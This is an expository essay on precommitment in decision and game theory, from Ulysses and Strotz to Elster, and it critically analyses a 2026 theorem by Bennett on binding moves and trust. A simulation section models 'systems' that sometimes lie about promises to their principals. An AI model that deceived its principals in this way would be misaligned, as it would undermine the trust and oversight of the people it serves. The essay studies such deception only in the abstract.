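# How a Binding Move Restricts a Later Self

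## Later selves, option sets and backward induction

People sometimes act now so that they will have fewer choices later. A gambler might ask a casino to turn him away at the door, or a general might burn the bridge behind his own army. Economists and philosophers call this precommitment, or self-binding. Research on precommitment covers when an extra option can do harm, even though it seems that anyone who does not want the option could ignore it. Most of this research belongs to decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. The idea has recently reached theories of consciousness too. Michael Timothy Bennett argued in 2026 that cooperation in a simple trust game depends on this kind of move.

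### Ulysses' two choices

The usual example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past an island where the Sirens sing so sweetly that sailors who hear them stay and die there. He wants to hear the song and still get home. On Circe's advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

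The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents Ulysses' problem as a decision tree, a diagram in which each fork is a choice and each branch is an action. At the first fork, Ulysses either has the crew tie him up or sails unconstrained. If he is tied up, he has no further choices to make and gets home with some loss of dignity. If he sails unconstrained, he reaches a second fork within earshot of the island, where he can either steer for the Sirens and stay there or keep to his course.

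| Path through the tree | Where it ends | His ranking at departure | His ranking within earshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes | Ithaca, humiliated | second | no choice left |
| Sail free, then stay | the island, for good | third | first |
| Sail free, then sail on | Ithaca, not humiliated | first | second |

An agent's option set consists of the actions open to it at a given point of choice. Within earshot of the Sirens, Ulysses would have two options if he were free, but the ropes leave him only one. A binding move is an action that removes at least one option from a later option set.

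The "later self" of Ulysses at departure is Ulysses within earshot of the Sirens, with the options and preferences he has there. The phrase is at first only a way of speaking about one agent at two times. The man who begs for release has the same body and memories as the man who gave the order. The tree has to specify only what he can do at the second fork and what he will want when he gets there.

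Some writers take the phrase "later self" more literally. The economist Robert Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". His *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) compares them to a family of brothers. The eldest divides each year's income from an estate among them all, knowing that he will be the next to die and that another brother will then take charge. Ulysses' tree doesn't depend on this picture, which matters only when someone asks whose wishes ought to prevail. The picture can also be taken too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) points out that an agent so fragmented that none of its large concerns lasts may be bound to choose inconsistently, so the puzzling agent is one whose concerns last but who still serves them badly.

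When he departs, Ulysses would rather sail on than stay, but within earshot of the Sirens he would rather stay. This is an example of time inconsistency, which means ranking future options one way in advance and another way when the time comes, with no new information. A captain who plans to land but turns away when he sees rocks is not being time-inconsistent, because he is responding sensibly to something he has learnt. Ulysses learns no new facts about the island, since Circe had already told him about it, even the sailors' bones in the meadow. One could object that he does learn how beautiful the song is, which would make the story a slightly impure example.

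Strotz asked how much weight he now gives to the champagne he will drink next 26 September. If the weight depends on that date being his birthday, it stays the same as the day approaches. If it depends on how far off the day is, it changes as time passes, and he may abandon his plan even though everything has turned out as he expected. Strotz let λ(*t* − τ) be the weight that a person at date τ gives to enjoyment at date *t*. He proved that someone who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan if, and only if, λ(*t*) = *k*<sup>*t*</sup> for some constant *k*, which means that each further year of delay must shrink the weight by the same proportion. With any other weighting, the planner will generally fail to follow the plan that is best today.

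### Working from the last choice to the first

A standard method for solving a tree of this sort is backward induction, which works out the last choice first. At the second fork Ulysses will stay with the Sirens, so "sail free" leads only to the island. At the first fork he is therefore choosing between Ithaca with some humiliation and the island for good, and he takes the ropes. Here the method uses the later self's ranking at the second fork and the present self's at the first. It would go wrong if he applied his present ranking at both.

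Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes the general procedure of backward induction for an agent whose ranking stays fixed. The agent starts from the end points of the decision tree, each of which has a known consequence, and carries the best attainable value back one fork at a time to the beginning. This requires a complete tree. In chess, nobody can follow every line of play to the end, so some branches stop at a position with no known value. Hammond's agent assigns an estimated value to each of these positions.

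Backward induction matters even more with two agents, because it shows which threats are credible. Suppose a baker has the only bakery in a town and a newcomer is thinking of opening another. The newcomer first decides whether to open. If he does, the baker either shares the trade with him or starts a price war. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| What happens | Newcomer | Baker |
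|---|---:|---:|
| He stays away | 0 | 10 |
| He opens, she shares the trade | 4 | 4 |
| He opens, she starts a price war | −3 | 1 |

The baker wants the newcomer to stay away, so she announces that she will start a price war if he opens. Once he has opened, though, she gets 4 from sharing and 1 from a price war, so she will share. The newcomer can work this out beforehand, and he opens because opening gives him 4 and staying away gives him 0. Her announcement was a costless promise, a statement about future conduct that doesn't change the option set or the payoffs.

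The threat is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. His strategy is "stay away" and hers is "start a price war if he opens". If she would fight, he does best to stay away, since 0 beats −3. If he stays away, she gets 10 whatever she had planned, so she has no reason to change her plan. But this equilibrium depends on a plan that she never has to carry out and would abandon if he opened. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point of the game onward, including points that the players do not expect to reach. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, he opens and she shares.

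If the baker can move before the newcomer decides, she can sign an irrevocable contract with her customers to undercut any other bakery in town. Signing removes "share the trade" from her later option set. If the newcomer knows about the contract, he knows he will get −3 by opening, so he stays away. She then gets 10 instead of 4, so losing an option has made her better off. If he doesn't know about the contract and opens anyway, she has to fight a price war and gets 1.

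The baker and Ulysses both gain from a restriction, but for different reasons. Ulysses expects to change his mind, whereas the baker always prefers 4 to 1 and needs to change what the newcomer expects. Game theorists sometimes call a plan like hers inconsistent, because she wants to have it before the newcomer decides and to be rid of it afterwards. But her ranking of the outcomes never changes, so she is not time-inconsistent in the sense that Ulysses is.

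The calculation also assumes that the newcomer knows her payoffs and expects her to act on them. If he thought she would enjoy a price war enough to value it at 5, the threat alone would keep him out.

### Three ways to face a predicted change of mind

Back on the ship, an agent who can foresee a change of preference may ignore it, plan around it or try to hold out against it. Suppose that, at departure, Ulysses values a dignified return at 10, a humiliating one at 8 and the island at 0. (These numbers are invented too.)

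A naive agent treats every path through the decision tree as available and starts on the best one. Naive Ulysses sees that "sail free, then sail on" has a value of 10, so he does not have himself tied to the mast. At the second choice, his later self stays with the Sirens and he ends up with 0, an outcome he had enough information to avoid.

Hammond's naive sailors make a different mistake. They think they are choosing between a short route past the island and a long detour, so their decision tree omits the dangerous choice at the second fork. Backward induction on that tree would not help them. Naivety can therefore mean either neglecting a known change of mind or never having suspected one, and better information can correct only the second kind.

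A sophisticated agent predicts what the later self will choose and treats the prediction as a fact about the world. If Ulysses is certain he will end up at the island if he sails free, he compares 8 for the ropes with 0 for sailing free and takes the ropes. If he instead puts the chance of giving in at *p*, sailing free is worth 10(1 − *p*) to him, and the ropes are better whenever *p* is above 0.2.

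Sophistication alone does not give an agent a way to bind himself. In Hammond's version, a sailor who understands the danger but has no protection against it takes the detour and arrives late. Circe then adds new branches to the tree, first wax for everybody's ears and then the mast, which also lets Ulysses hear the song. He can restrict his later option set only because Circe has given him these earlier options. He can make the arrangement after turning towards the island, but he must make it before he hears any of the song.

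The resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even if another option later looks better. A resolute Ulysses would sail unbound, hear the Sirens and get home with a payoff of 10, two more than the sophisticated agent gets. Some critics therefore argue that the real Ulysses is no model of rationality over time. They concede that he chooses sensibly at the first fork, but object that he has to tie himself up to escape his own later choice.

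The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory questions whether resolute choice is open to him, and sides with the sophisticated agent. In the tree, he will prefer, all things considered, to stay, so a resolute choice would have to go against that preference. If he cares about keeping to his plans, that care should already appear in his ranking of the outcomes, and he sails on simply because he prefers to. If his plan leaves him unable to do otherwise, the second fork was never a free choice and the tree is wrong.

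The entry also notes that resolute choice does not strictly fit Ulysses' case. Its defenders typically have in mind agents who violate the independence axiom, a rule of expected utility theory that an outcome shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Such agents can run into trouble over a series of choices even if their tastes stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice reports that other philosophers defend resoluteness more broadly, arguing that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do even when it changes no payoff. For the Ulysses of the decision tree, whose attitudes do change, the objection seems right, because telling him to be resolute assumes away the weakness that made the ropes useful.

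### From bargaining to the mast, 1956 to 1979

Two separate lines of work brought the idea into economics in the mid-1950s. Thomas Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) dealt with cases like the baker's. A negotiator can make a threat or a final offer believable by visibly giving up some of his options or attaching a penalty to them. Schelling included an expanded version of the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where it became part of his account of deterrence.

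Strotz's paper (usually cited as 1956, in a journal volume dated 1955–1956) considers a single consumer with no opponent. He spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, reconsiders as he goes and departs from his own plan. If he never notices this pattern, he becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. If he notices, he can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his later self, or he can plan consistently, which means picking the best plan among those he will actually follow. Ulysses at the mast is precommitting, while the sailor on the detour is planning consistently. Strotz took his epigraph from Homer's lines about the ropes, and he admitted to modestly precommitting himself by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

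He thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and his answer was uncertainty. Someone unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will give something up to keep options open, which conflicts with any wish to close them.

Over the next two decades economists took up the changing-tastes side of the problem. Robert Pollak worked on it in 1968, and in 1976 Hammond described the "potential addict", whose first taste changes what he wants next. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler complained that economists, "most notably Strotz", had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. The same year, Schelling combined the two lines of work by treating a dieter or a smoker as a pair of selves in conflict.

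The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses tied to the mast the subject's emblem in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He treated Ulysses as the model case of someone rational enough to plan but weak enough to stray, who therefore has to achieve rationality indirectly. He also applied the model to politics. He held at the time that an electorate protects itself against its own later impulses when it leaves interest rates to a central bank or adopts a constitution that only a supermajority can amend.

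## Bennett's theorem on binding and trust

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) analyses a game closer to the baker's case than to Ulysses's. Player *a* does not expect to change its mind. It would always like to exploit player *b*, and *b* refuses to deal with it because *b* knows this. Both would be better off if *a* could give up the chance to exploit *b* and let *b* see that it had done so. Like the baker, *a* would be giving up an option in order to be believed, but it would be making a promise rather than a threat.

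The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published Bennett's paper in May 2026, in the proceedings of its symposium series. The paper's wider subject is what could count as public evidence of consciousness in a machine, but one can examine the theorem about trust without taking a view on that.

### Solving the game

Theorem 5 concerns a game in which *a* may pay a cost *c* to remove its exploit action before *b* decides whether to trust it. Bennett makes three claims about this game:

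- If *a* has no way to bind itself, the only subgame perfect equilibrium has no trust.
- If *a* can bind itself and *c* is below 1, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which *a* binds itself, *b* trusts it, and the payoffs are 1 − *c* for *a* and 1 for *b*.
- To carry out the binding move, *a* needs what Bennett calls a third-order self, a model of itself nested inside its model of *b*.

Bennett puts his full proofs in a supplement. The derivation below is a reconstruction from the statement of the theorem, and its payoffs are illustrative. Suppose *b* is deciding whether to hand *a* some money to invest. If *a* cooperates, they share the profit, and if *a* exploits *b*, *a* keeps everything. To bind itself, *a* pays a bank 0.3 to hold the money in an account that *a* cannot empty alone.

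| What happens | *a* gets | *b* gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| *a* does not bind itself, *b* refuses | 0 | 0 |
| *a* does not bind itself, *b* trusts, *a* cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| *a* does not bind itself, *b* trusts, *a* exploits | 2 | −1 |
| *a* binds itself, *b* refuses | −0.3 | 0 |
| *a* binds itself, *b* trusts, *a* cooperates | 0.7 | 1 |

Suppose first that *a* has not bound itself. Once *b* has handed over the money, *a* gets 2 by exploiting and 1 by cooperating, so it exploits. One step earlier, *b* expects −1 from trusting and 0 from refusing, so *b* refuses. Both get 0, although both would prefer the outcome in which each gets 1. A costless promise from *a* would not change these payoffs.

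If *a* has bound itself, its only option once it has the money is to cooperate. *b* therefore gets 1 for trusting and 0 for refusing, so *b* trusts. At the first choice, then, *a* gets 0.7 if it binds itself and 0 if it doesn't, so it pays the bank.

The same comparison explains why *c* has to be below 1. Trust is worth 1 to *a*, so *a* binds if *c* is below 1, is indifferent if *c* is exactly 1, and does not bind if *c* is above 1. Bennett claims only that a trusting equilibrium exists, but with these payoffs and *c* below 1, it is also the only subgame perfect equilibrium, because neither player is ever indifferent between two actions.

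The limit of 1 also depends on *a* paying the whole cost. If the bank charged 1.2, *a* would not bind, even though trust would bring the players a total of 2. If *b* could contribute 0.5 towards the fee, *a* would end up with 0.3 and *b* with 0.5, and both would gain. Bennett's game does not include side payments like this.

### What Bennett assumes and what he derives

Under the rules of the game, binding removes the exploit action. Bennett does not derive this effect or explain how an agent could acquire such a move. The rules also make binding irreversible and let *b* see it without error. The result can change if *b* might misread the move. Both players know all the payoffs. The game treats the *a* that binds and the *a* that later receives the money as one agent, an assumption that Perrier and Bennett discuss for agents built on language models.

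These assumptions imply that *b* will trust an *a* that has bound itself, and that *a* will gain more than it loses by binding itself. The result is substantive because it holds even if neither player is kind or loyal, but Schelling had described the same logic by 1960. Bennett cites both him and Elster as motivation.

The claim about the third-order self is the new part, and it needs a further premise connecting the binding move to Bennett's theory of selves. The game consists only of moves, payoffs and what each player knows, so backward induction can show which moves a payoff-maximising player will choose, but not what kind of internal machinery the player needs to make them.

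### Causal identities and orders of self

Bennett defines selves in a small formal language. An organism's vocabulary is a finite set of basic conditions. A statement is a set of these conditions that can all hold together. The extension of a statement is the set of its completions, which are the statement itself and every longer statement that contains it.

He then divides an organism's history into intervention episodes, which an agent brought about, and observation episodes, which the organism witnessed. A causal identity is a statement that belongs to every intervention episode and no observation episode, so it works as a tag for whatever that agent does.

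An invented animal has a vocabulary of four conditions: the scene shifts, the eye muscles fire, it is day, and it is night. When the animal moves its eyes, by day or by night, the muscles fire and the scene shifts. When a branch sways in front of it, the scene shifts but the muscles do not fire. "The scene shifts" cannot be the tag, because it holds in all of these episodes. Either "the muscles fire" or "the muscles fire and the scene shifts" would work.

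Where several statements would work, Bennett's rule picks the one with the largest extension. "The muscles fire" has six completions, since they may or may not include the scene shift and may mention day, night or neither. "The muscles fire and the scene shifts" has only three. The animal should therefore use "the muscles fire" as its tag. Bennett calls such a tag, which an organism uses to recognise its own interventions, a first-order self.

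A second-order self is *a*'s model of how *b* models *a*. Bennett writes it as *c* with the superscript *ba* and the subscript *a*. His Theorem 4 uses the example of a speaker that has to send one bit to a listener. Half of all listeners take the signal literally and half reverse it, and the speaker doesn't know which kind it is addressing. If the speaker cannot learn anything about the listener, it succeeds at most half the time. If it can first send a test signal, see how the listener interprets it and adjust the real message, it succeeds every time. According to Bennett, this adjustment requires a second-order self.

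The third-order self has the superscript *baba*, which stands for *a*'s model of *b*'s model of *a*'s model of *b*'s model of *a*. Bennett connects this level with long-term planning and with binding one's later self in a way that others can recognise.

The trust game seems to need fewer levels than this. To decide whether to bind itself, *a* has to predict whether *b* will trust it, and *b*'s decision depends on what *b* expects *a* to do with the money. So *a* needs a model of *b*'s model of *a*, which by Bennett's definition is a second-order self. If *a* has bound itself, *b* doesn't need to know what *a* wants, because *a* can only cooperate.

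Bennett's game rules out one case in which the extra levels could matter, because the exploit action really has gone and *b* knows it. Otherwise, *b* might wonder whether *a* was so keen to bind itself because it had found a way round the bank and was counting on *b* not to suspect it. Then *a* would have to consider what *b* thinks *a* is trying to make *b* believe. Bennett could answer that a third-order self is what lets *b* see the binding. That may be true of some real negotiations, but in the game *b* can see the binding by assumption.

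Bennett also describes the connection in two ways. In the theorem, an agent needs a third-order self to bind itself. In his account of the related experiment, he writes that a third-order self implies the ability to bind. Neither claim follows from the other. For example, an agent could have the nested model but no bank to go to. It would then understand why *b* refused but be unable to do anything about it.

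### A machine that binds itself

An automaton is a useful test of whether binding requires a third-order self. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that accepts deposits and invests them. One of its circuits would let it divert the money to its own account. Each time someone switches the machine on, it burns out the fuse in that circuit, at a cost of 0.3. The machine has no model of its investors or of itself.

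An investor who sees the dead fuse through a glass panel has the same reason to trust the machine as *b* had to trust *a*. The payoffs are again 0.7 and 1. The machine has made a binding move and obtained a trust equilibrium, apparently without a third-order self.

Bennett could reply that the engineer did the binding. The engineer understood what investors fear and built the fuse to reassure them, so the necessary self-model exists outside the machine. This reply works for some cases, such as a safe with a time lock, which isn't making a commitment of its own. But trial and error could produce the same machine without anyone understanding investors. Suppose a factory made thousands of machines with random start-up routines and copied those that earned the most. The fuse-burners would earn 0.7 and the others nothing, so later batches would consist mostly of fuse-burners.

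A better reply is to narrow the claim to agents that bind themselves only when it helps. The machine burns its fuse for everyone. Suppose half the investors will trust any machine with a burned fuse and the other half will never trust a machine. The machine earns 0.7 from the first group and loses 0.3 on the second, for an average of 0.2. An agent that could tell the groups apart would bind itself only for willing investors and would average 0.35. To do that, it needs some internal state that varies with how each investor will respond to it.

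Real people do seem to differ in this way. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer-controlled opponents. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some participants never cooperated, while others always did. The experiment didn't involve binding moves, so it doesn't measure how often people would trust a machine with a burnt fuse. It does show that some people will cooperate with a program, and that a machine that treated everyone alike would sometimes misjudge the person it was dealing with.

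This narrower claim is plausible, but it still doesn't establish a third-order self. A device with a sensor and a single switch could remember whether an investor will trust a machine that has bound itself, which is all the selective agent has to remember about each investor. Such a device could also remember whether the listener reversed the test signal, which is all the speaker in Theorem 4 has to remember.

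Bennett can read his theorem in two ways. If any state that plays the right role counts as a self of the relevant order, a simple device might have one, and the theorem has little to do with the narrative planning he associates with third-order selves. If a self requires a richer model, the fuse-burning machine is a counterexample. The first reading fits his definitions better, since they refer only to statements and episodes. It also makes the theorem weaker evidence for anything like a human self, although Bennett says his theorems do not give sufficient conditions for conscious experience.

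### Experiment 3

Bennett's third experiment is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program generates many games at random and works out the result of each. He calls the players the system and the principal, corresponding to *a* and *b*. The payoffs vary from game to game, but each player always ranks the outcomes in the same order. The system prefers exploiting a trusting principal to cooperating, and cooperating to getting no trust. The principal prefers cooperation to refusing trust, and refusing trust to being exploited.

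The program calculates how often trust appears in equilibrium when the system stays silent, when it makes a promise at no loss to itself, and when it takes a one-time loss to bind itself. The horizon is the number of rounds in which the players interact.

| What the system does | Horizon | Trust rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays silent | 1 | 0 |
| Makes a costless promise | 1 | 0 |
| Binds itself | 1 | 0.442 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.525) |
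| Binds itself | 5 | 0.950 |

The rate of binding rises with the horizon because binding reduces the system's payoff only once, while the resulting trust adds to it in every round. Suppose each round of trust adds 1 and binding subtracts 2.5. By binding itself, the system would lose 1.5 over one round and 0.5 over two, but gain 0.5 over three rounds and 2.5 over five. It would therefore stay unbound at horizons of one or two rounds and bind itself at horizons of three or more.

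On this account, 0.442 is roughly the share of games in which the cost of binding is less than the value of one round of trust, and 0.950 is the share in which it is less than the value of five rounds. Both figures depend on how the program draws its payoffs and costs. Doubling the cost of binding would lower both rates, and if the system incurred that cost in every round, the rates would not rise with the horizon. So 0.442 is not an estimate of how often binding leads to trust among people or machines.

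Bennett obtained the 95% interval by resampling the random games, so it measures only how much the random choice of games could have affected the average. It is about as wide as one would expect from 120 yes-or-no results. The simulated players never learn, make mistakes or misunderstand a binding move.

The two zeros follow from the order of the payoffs. In the last round, an unbound system always gains by exploiting, so the principal refuses. Since the principal will refuse in the last round whatever happens earlier, the system has no future trust to protect in the round before, and it would exploit there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round, and a promise that leaves the payoffs unchanged does not affect it.

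Bennett says Experiment 3 would falsify his claim about binding if costless promises produced trust in the basic model. But given the order of the payoffs, a correctly written program could not have produced that result. The simulation is best seen as a demonstration of the theorem across many payoff tables. A test that could have contradicted his claim would need players whose behaviour was not already determined by the rules, such as human participants or programs that learn by playing.

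### Honest and lying systems

Bennett also ran a version in which principals are unsure whether a system keeps its promises or lies with a certain probability. Promises alone produced trust at a rate of 0.633. Binding did better only from horizon 2, where its rate was 0.750. For a single round, promises did better than binding, which had reached only 0.442 in the basic model.

The illustrative payoffs show how this can happen. If *b* trusts, it gains 1 when *a* cooperates and loses 1 when *a* exploits it, so *b* will trust when the chance of cooperation is above one half. Suppose half of all systems are honest and the rest break their promises 60% of the time. Then 70% of promises are kept, and *b* can expect to gain 0.4 by accepting one. If only 20% of systems were honest and the rest broke their promises 90% of the time, 28% of promises would be kept and *b* would refuse them.

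Bennett explains this by treating a promise as evidence about which type of system made it. A promise can also work more simply, because an honest system that might otherwise have exploited *b* will cooperate if it has promised to. A promise could therefore matter even if honest and lying systems promised equally often, so that *b* could learn nothing about the type from it.

This version limits what Bennett can conclude. After the basic model he writes, "If I cannot bind my future self, I cannot be trusted." That is true of an agent known to exploit people whenever it benefits, but an agent that might be honest can sometimes gain trust by making a promise. Bennett partly allows for this when he says that promises should fail "without additional type information", though his claim about trust omits that condition.

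People don't usually treat strangers as certain to exploit them either. In 1995, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran a trust game in which each first mover could send real money to an anonymous person who was free to keep it all. Most sent something. This doesn't refute Theorem 5, because a theorist can say that the participants cared about fairness as well as money, and so played a game with different payoffs. But it means that the theorem applies to fewer human dealings than the sums of money alone might suggest.

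One could try to rescue the slogan by treating honesty as an internal form of binding, but this would hide a difference between the two and change Theorem 5, where binding is a separate move that *a* chooses and pays for. An honest person who would feel terrible about breaking a promise may be as reliable as someone who has signed a contract. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* shows, however, that informal agreements between such people need not work exactly like binding contracts, even though they keep their word and so never suffer for breaking it.

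### Trust through reputation

Even a selfish agent that cannot bind itself may behave well if others will hear about it. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed this in 1982 for a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. If both players are selfish and each knows the other is, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. But if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the opponent's previous move), the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate most of the time.

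Similar reasoning applies to the investment game. Suppose *a* meets a new investor in each round, who can see what *a* did in earlier rounds. All investors initially think there is a 30% chance that *a* is honest and always cooperates, and that otherwise it is selfish. If there were only one round, *a* would exploit the investor if selfish, so the chance of cooperation would be only 0.3 and the investor would refuse to invest.

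If there are two rounds, however, the first investor will trust *a*. A selfish *a* will certainly exploit the second investor if it can, so it has a reason to look honest in the first round. In equilibrium it cooperates in that round with probability 3/7. The overall chance of cooperation is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, which is high enough for the first investor.

If *a* cooperates, the second investor raises the probability that *a* is honest to 0.3/0.6, or one half. This leaves the second investor indifferent, and in equilibrium the investor trusts *a* half the time. A selfish *a* gets 2 by exploiting the first investor and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates first, it gets 1 plus a one-half chance of exploiting the second investor for 2, an expected total of 2. The two options are equally good, so it has no reason to depart from its plan.

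With one round, an investor will trust *a* only if they think the chance that it is honest is above 1/2. With two rounds, the first investor's threshold is 1/4, and each additional round halves it again. With ten rounds, it is 1/1,024. A very small doubt about whether *a* is selfish can therefore replace the binding move, at least in the early rounds.

Investors don't need even this doubt to trust *a* if the game has no known last round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and investors trust *a* until it exploits somebody. Then *a* expects to earn 1/(1 − δ) in total if it always cooperates, and 2 if it exploits immediately. It will cooperate if δ is at least one half, even if everybody knows it is selfish.

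These results count against the broader claim that trust requires binding, but they do not contradict the theorem, since Bennett's players meet once and *b* knows what *a* wants. Bennett could call a reputation a kind of binding, because an agent with a good name will lose something by exploiting people. But the exploit action remains open, and in the two-round game a selfish *a* uses it on the last investor who trusts *a*. A binding move would have protected that investor too. Binding therefore matters most when people deal with each other only once, when they know which dealing will be the last, or when nobody keeps a record.

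Bennett might also argue that an agent needs a model of itself to care about its reputation. A selfish player who cooperates to seem honest is thinking about how others see it. But cooperation is worthwhile because a player might be using tit-for-tat, and a very simple program can use that strategy, since it only has to remember the opponent's last move.

### Binding and weakness

Binding seems to conflict with a principle that Bennett uses throughout his theory. He calls the size of a policy's extension its weakness. In his view, a learner that doesn't know its future constraints should choose the weakest policy that is correct so far, because that policy commits the learner to as little as possible and so remains compatible with the most futures. A binding move, by contrast, commits *a* to cooperation.

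Bennett's Experiment 1 compares choosing the weakest policy with choosing the one that has the shortest description. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, choosing the weakest lost nothing compared with the best possible choice, while choosing the shortest lost about 13.0 bits on average. Each bit lost halves the odds that the policy carries over correctly to new cases. When some constraints were more likely than others, choosing the weakest lost about 0.2 bits and choosing the shortest about 7.3. These results support keeping options open when one knows little about what is coming. Strotz gave a similar reason why people so rarely precommit.

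In the trust game, however, *a* knows that *b* will not hand over the money if *a* stays unbound, so *a* will never get to choose between exploiting and cooperating. The option to exploit is therefore worth nothing to *a*, and by giving it up *a* loses only the fee. But if *b* would have trusted *a* anyway, perhaps because *b* took it for honest, *a* could have had 2 by exploiting *b* or 1 by cooperating without a fee, and binding would leave it with 0.7.

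Weakness and binding are also easier to reconcile because Bennett's rule compares only correct policies. If the task is to obtain *b*'s trust, refusing to bind leaves more actions open but fails at the task, so the rule excludes it. The rule can still help choose between ways of binding. Suppose *a* could reassure *b* either by putting this one deposit beyond its own reach or by giving the bank control of everything it owns. Both would work, but weakness would favour restricting only the deposit, which seems sensible advice for anyone who has to make a commitment.

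Bennett holds that the pressure towards weak policies also produces the hierarchy of selves, including the part that makes binding moves legible to others. Theorem 5 does not mention weakness, so this claim depends on other results, of which Theorem 6 is the most relevant. If every correct policy for a task implies a particular statement about the self, and that statement is itself a correct policy, then a learner that always prefers the weakest correct policy can converge on that statement. To apply this to trust, Bennett would have to show that every correct policy for the trust game implies a third-order self. The machine that burns its fuse whenever someone switches it on follows a correct policy for that game, but its policy doesn't appear to imply any model of the investor.

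## What counts as a binding move

The fuse-burning machine loses an option, as Bennett's player *a* does when it pays the bank. Whether the machine has also bound itself depends on what else binding requires. Jon Elster proposed a set of conditions in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, and much of the later discussion starts from them.

### Elster's conditions

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) retells the story with Ulysses as an office worker. His way home to dinner with Penelope takes him past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in, and he expects that by then he will want to join them. As Verbeek reports Elster's definition, Ulysses commits himself if he acts now so that his later alternatives are a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, meaning that at least one is removed and none is added. If he walks past the bar, his later options are {go in, go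 home}, but if he takes another street, they are only {go home}, so the detour commits him.

The comparison is between the options Ulysses has later and those he would have had at the same time without the move. If the bar is shut that evening, the detour removes no options, even if he thinks it does.

Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions as commitments, quotes a longer list of conditions from Elster's book:

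- The agent must act in order to make a later decision more likely.
- If the act changes the later option set, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
- The act must set some causal process going in the outside world.
- The act must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
- The agent must do something, and not merely leave something undone.

### Lunch, lost keys and burnt bridges

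Nearly every action removes some option. Anyone who spends £12 on lunch cannot spend it on a cinema ticket that evening. Lunch fails the subset test only on the technicality that it also adds options, since a person who has eaten can do things in the afternoon that a hungry person cannot. If the £12 falls down a drain instead, no options are added, so a definition based only on option sets would count the accident as a commitment.

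Elster's first condition excludes restrictions that are accidents or side effects. Rothwell illustrates it with two smokers, one of whom stops buying cigarettes in order to quit, while the other leaves her pack at home by mistake. Neither has a cigarette to hand, but only the first has bound himself. A general who burns a bridge to delay his pursuers loses his line of retreat as a side effect, so he has not made a binding move. He would have made one if he had burned the bridge to stop his own troops from running away, even though his options afterward would be the same.

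A binding move differs from an ordinary irreversible one in that the agent makes it in order to remove an option. Other people may not care about the reason. For example, the enemy across the river faces an army that cannot retreat, whether or not the army meant to give up that option.

Bennett could also use this condition to reply that the fuse-burning machine loses an option but doesn't bind itself, because it has no aims. This reply is weaker for the machines that the factory selected. They burn their fuses because fuse-burners earned more, and fuse-burners earned more because the option was gone. That is at least something like acting for a reason, though Elster had an intention in mind. Even if binding requires an aim, wanting to be rid of an option seems much simpler than having a third-order self.

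The baker's contract fits the condition a little awkwardly, because she signs it to make a price war certain if the newcomer opens but hopes never to fight one. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment, and her contract is strategic.

### The remaining conditions

Verbeek thinks the subset formula is too strict. Suppose Ulysses goes to an evening lecture so that he won't pass the bar. He can no longer go into the bar, but he can now ask the speaker a question, so his new option set only overlaps with the old one. Verbeek suggests that this should still count as commitment, which seems right, since the extra options don't bring back the lost one. Elster's wording, as Rothwell quotes it, already allows this case, because it excludes only a new set that contains everything in the old one, and Ulysses's new set leaves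 out going to the bar.

A better test is therefore whether the move removes at least one option that would have been open. The move may add other options, as long as none is a substitute for the one it removed. If the lecture hall has its own bar and Ulysses's friends are drinking there, he has changed only where he will spend the evening.

Verbeek also rejects the condition about resistance, arguing that it has nothing to do with whether the act works. A smoker might find a month in a monastery without tobacco harder than refusing cigarettes at home, but he still couldn't smoke there. The condition is better read as advice about which devices are worth trying. In Rothwell's example, a smoker who plans to build up her discipline at the gym will not get far if going to the gym takes as much willpower as not smoking. The condition also compares the effort of binding only with the effort of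 resisting unaided, when the comparison with the effort of getting free again matters more.

Elster asks for a process in the outside world because someone who has often broken resolutions has little reason to rely on another one. Some philosophers hold instead that a decision can bind by itself. Elster's last condition is hard to apply, as he noted. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes has, strictly speaking, only left something undone. Rothwell takes the condition to require a deliberate choice, and on that reading the smoker meets it.

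### Six kinds of device

Elster returned to the subject in 2000 in *Ulysses Revisited*. People discard options, delay rewards and impose costs on themselves, though he observes that, on the face of it, nobody would have a motive to do so. They also hide things from themselves, try to change their own preferences and hand their choices to others. Suppose Nora has saved £1,000 for December and expects to be tempted to spend it in October.

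| Device | What Nora does now | What she can do in October |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | uses an account that nobody can open before December | nothing |
| Pricing | uses an account with a £50 withdrawal fee | spend £950 |
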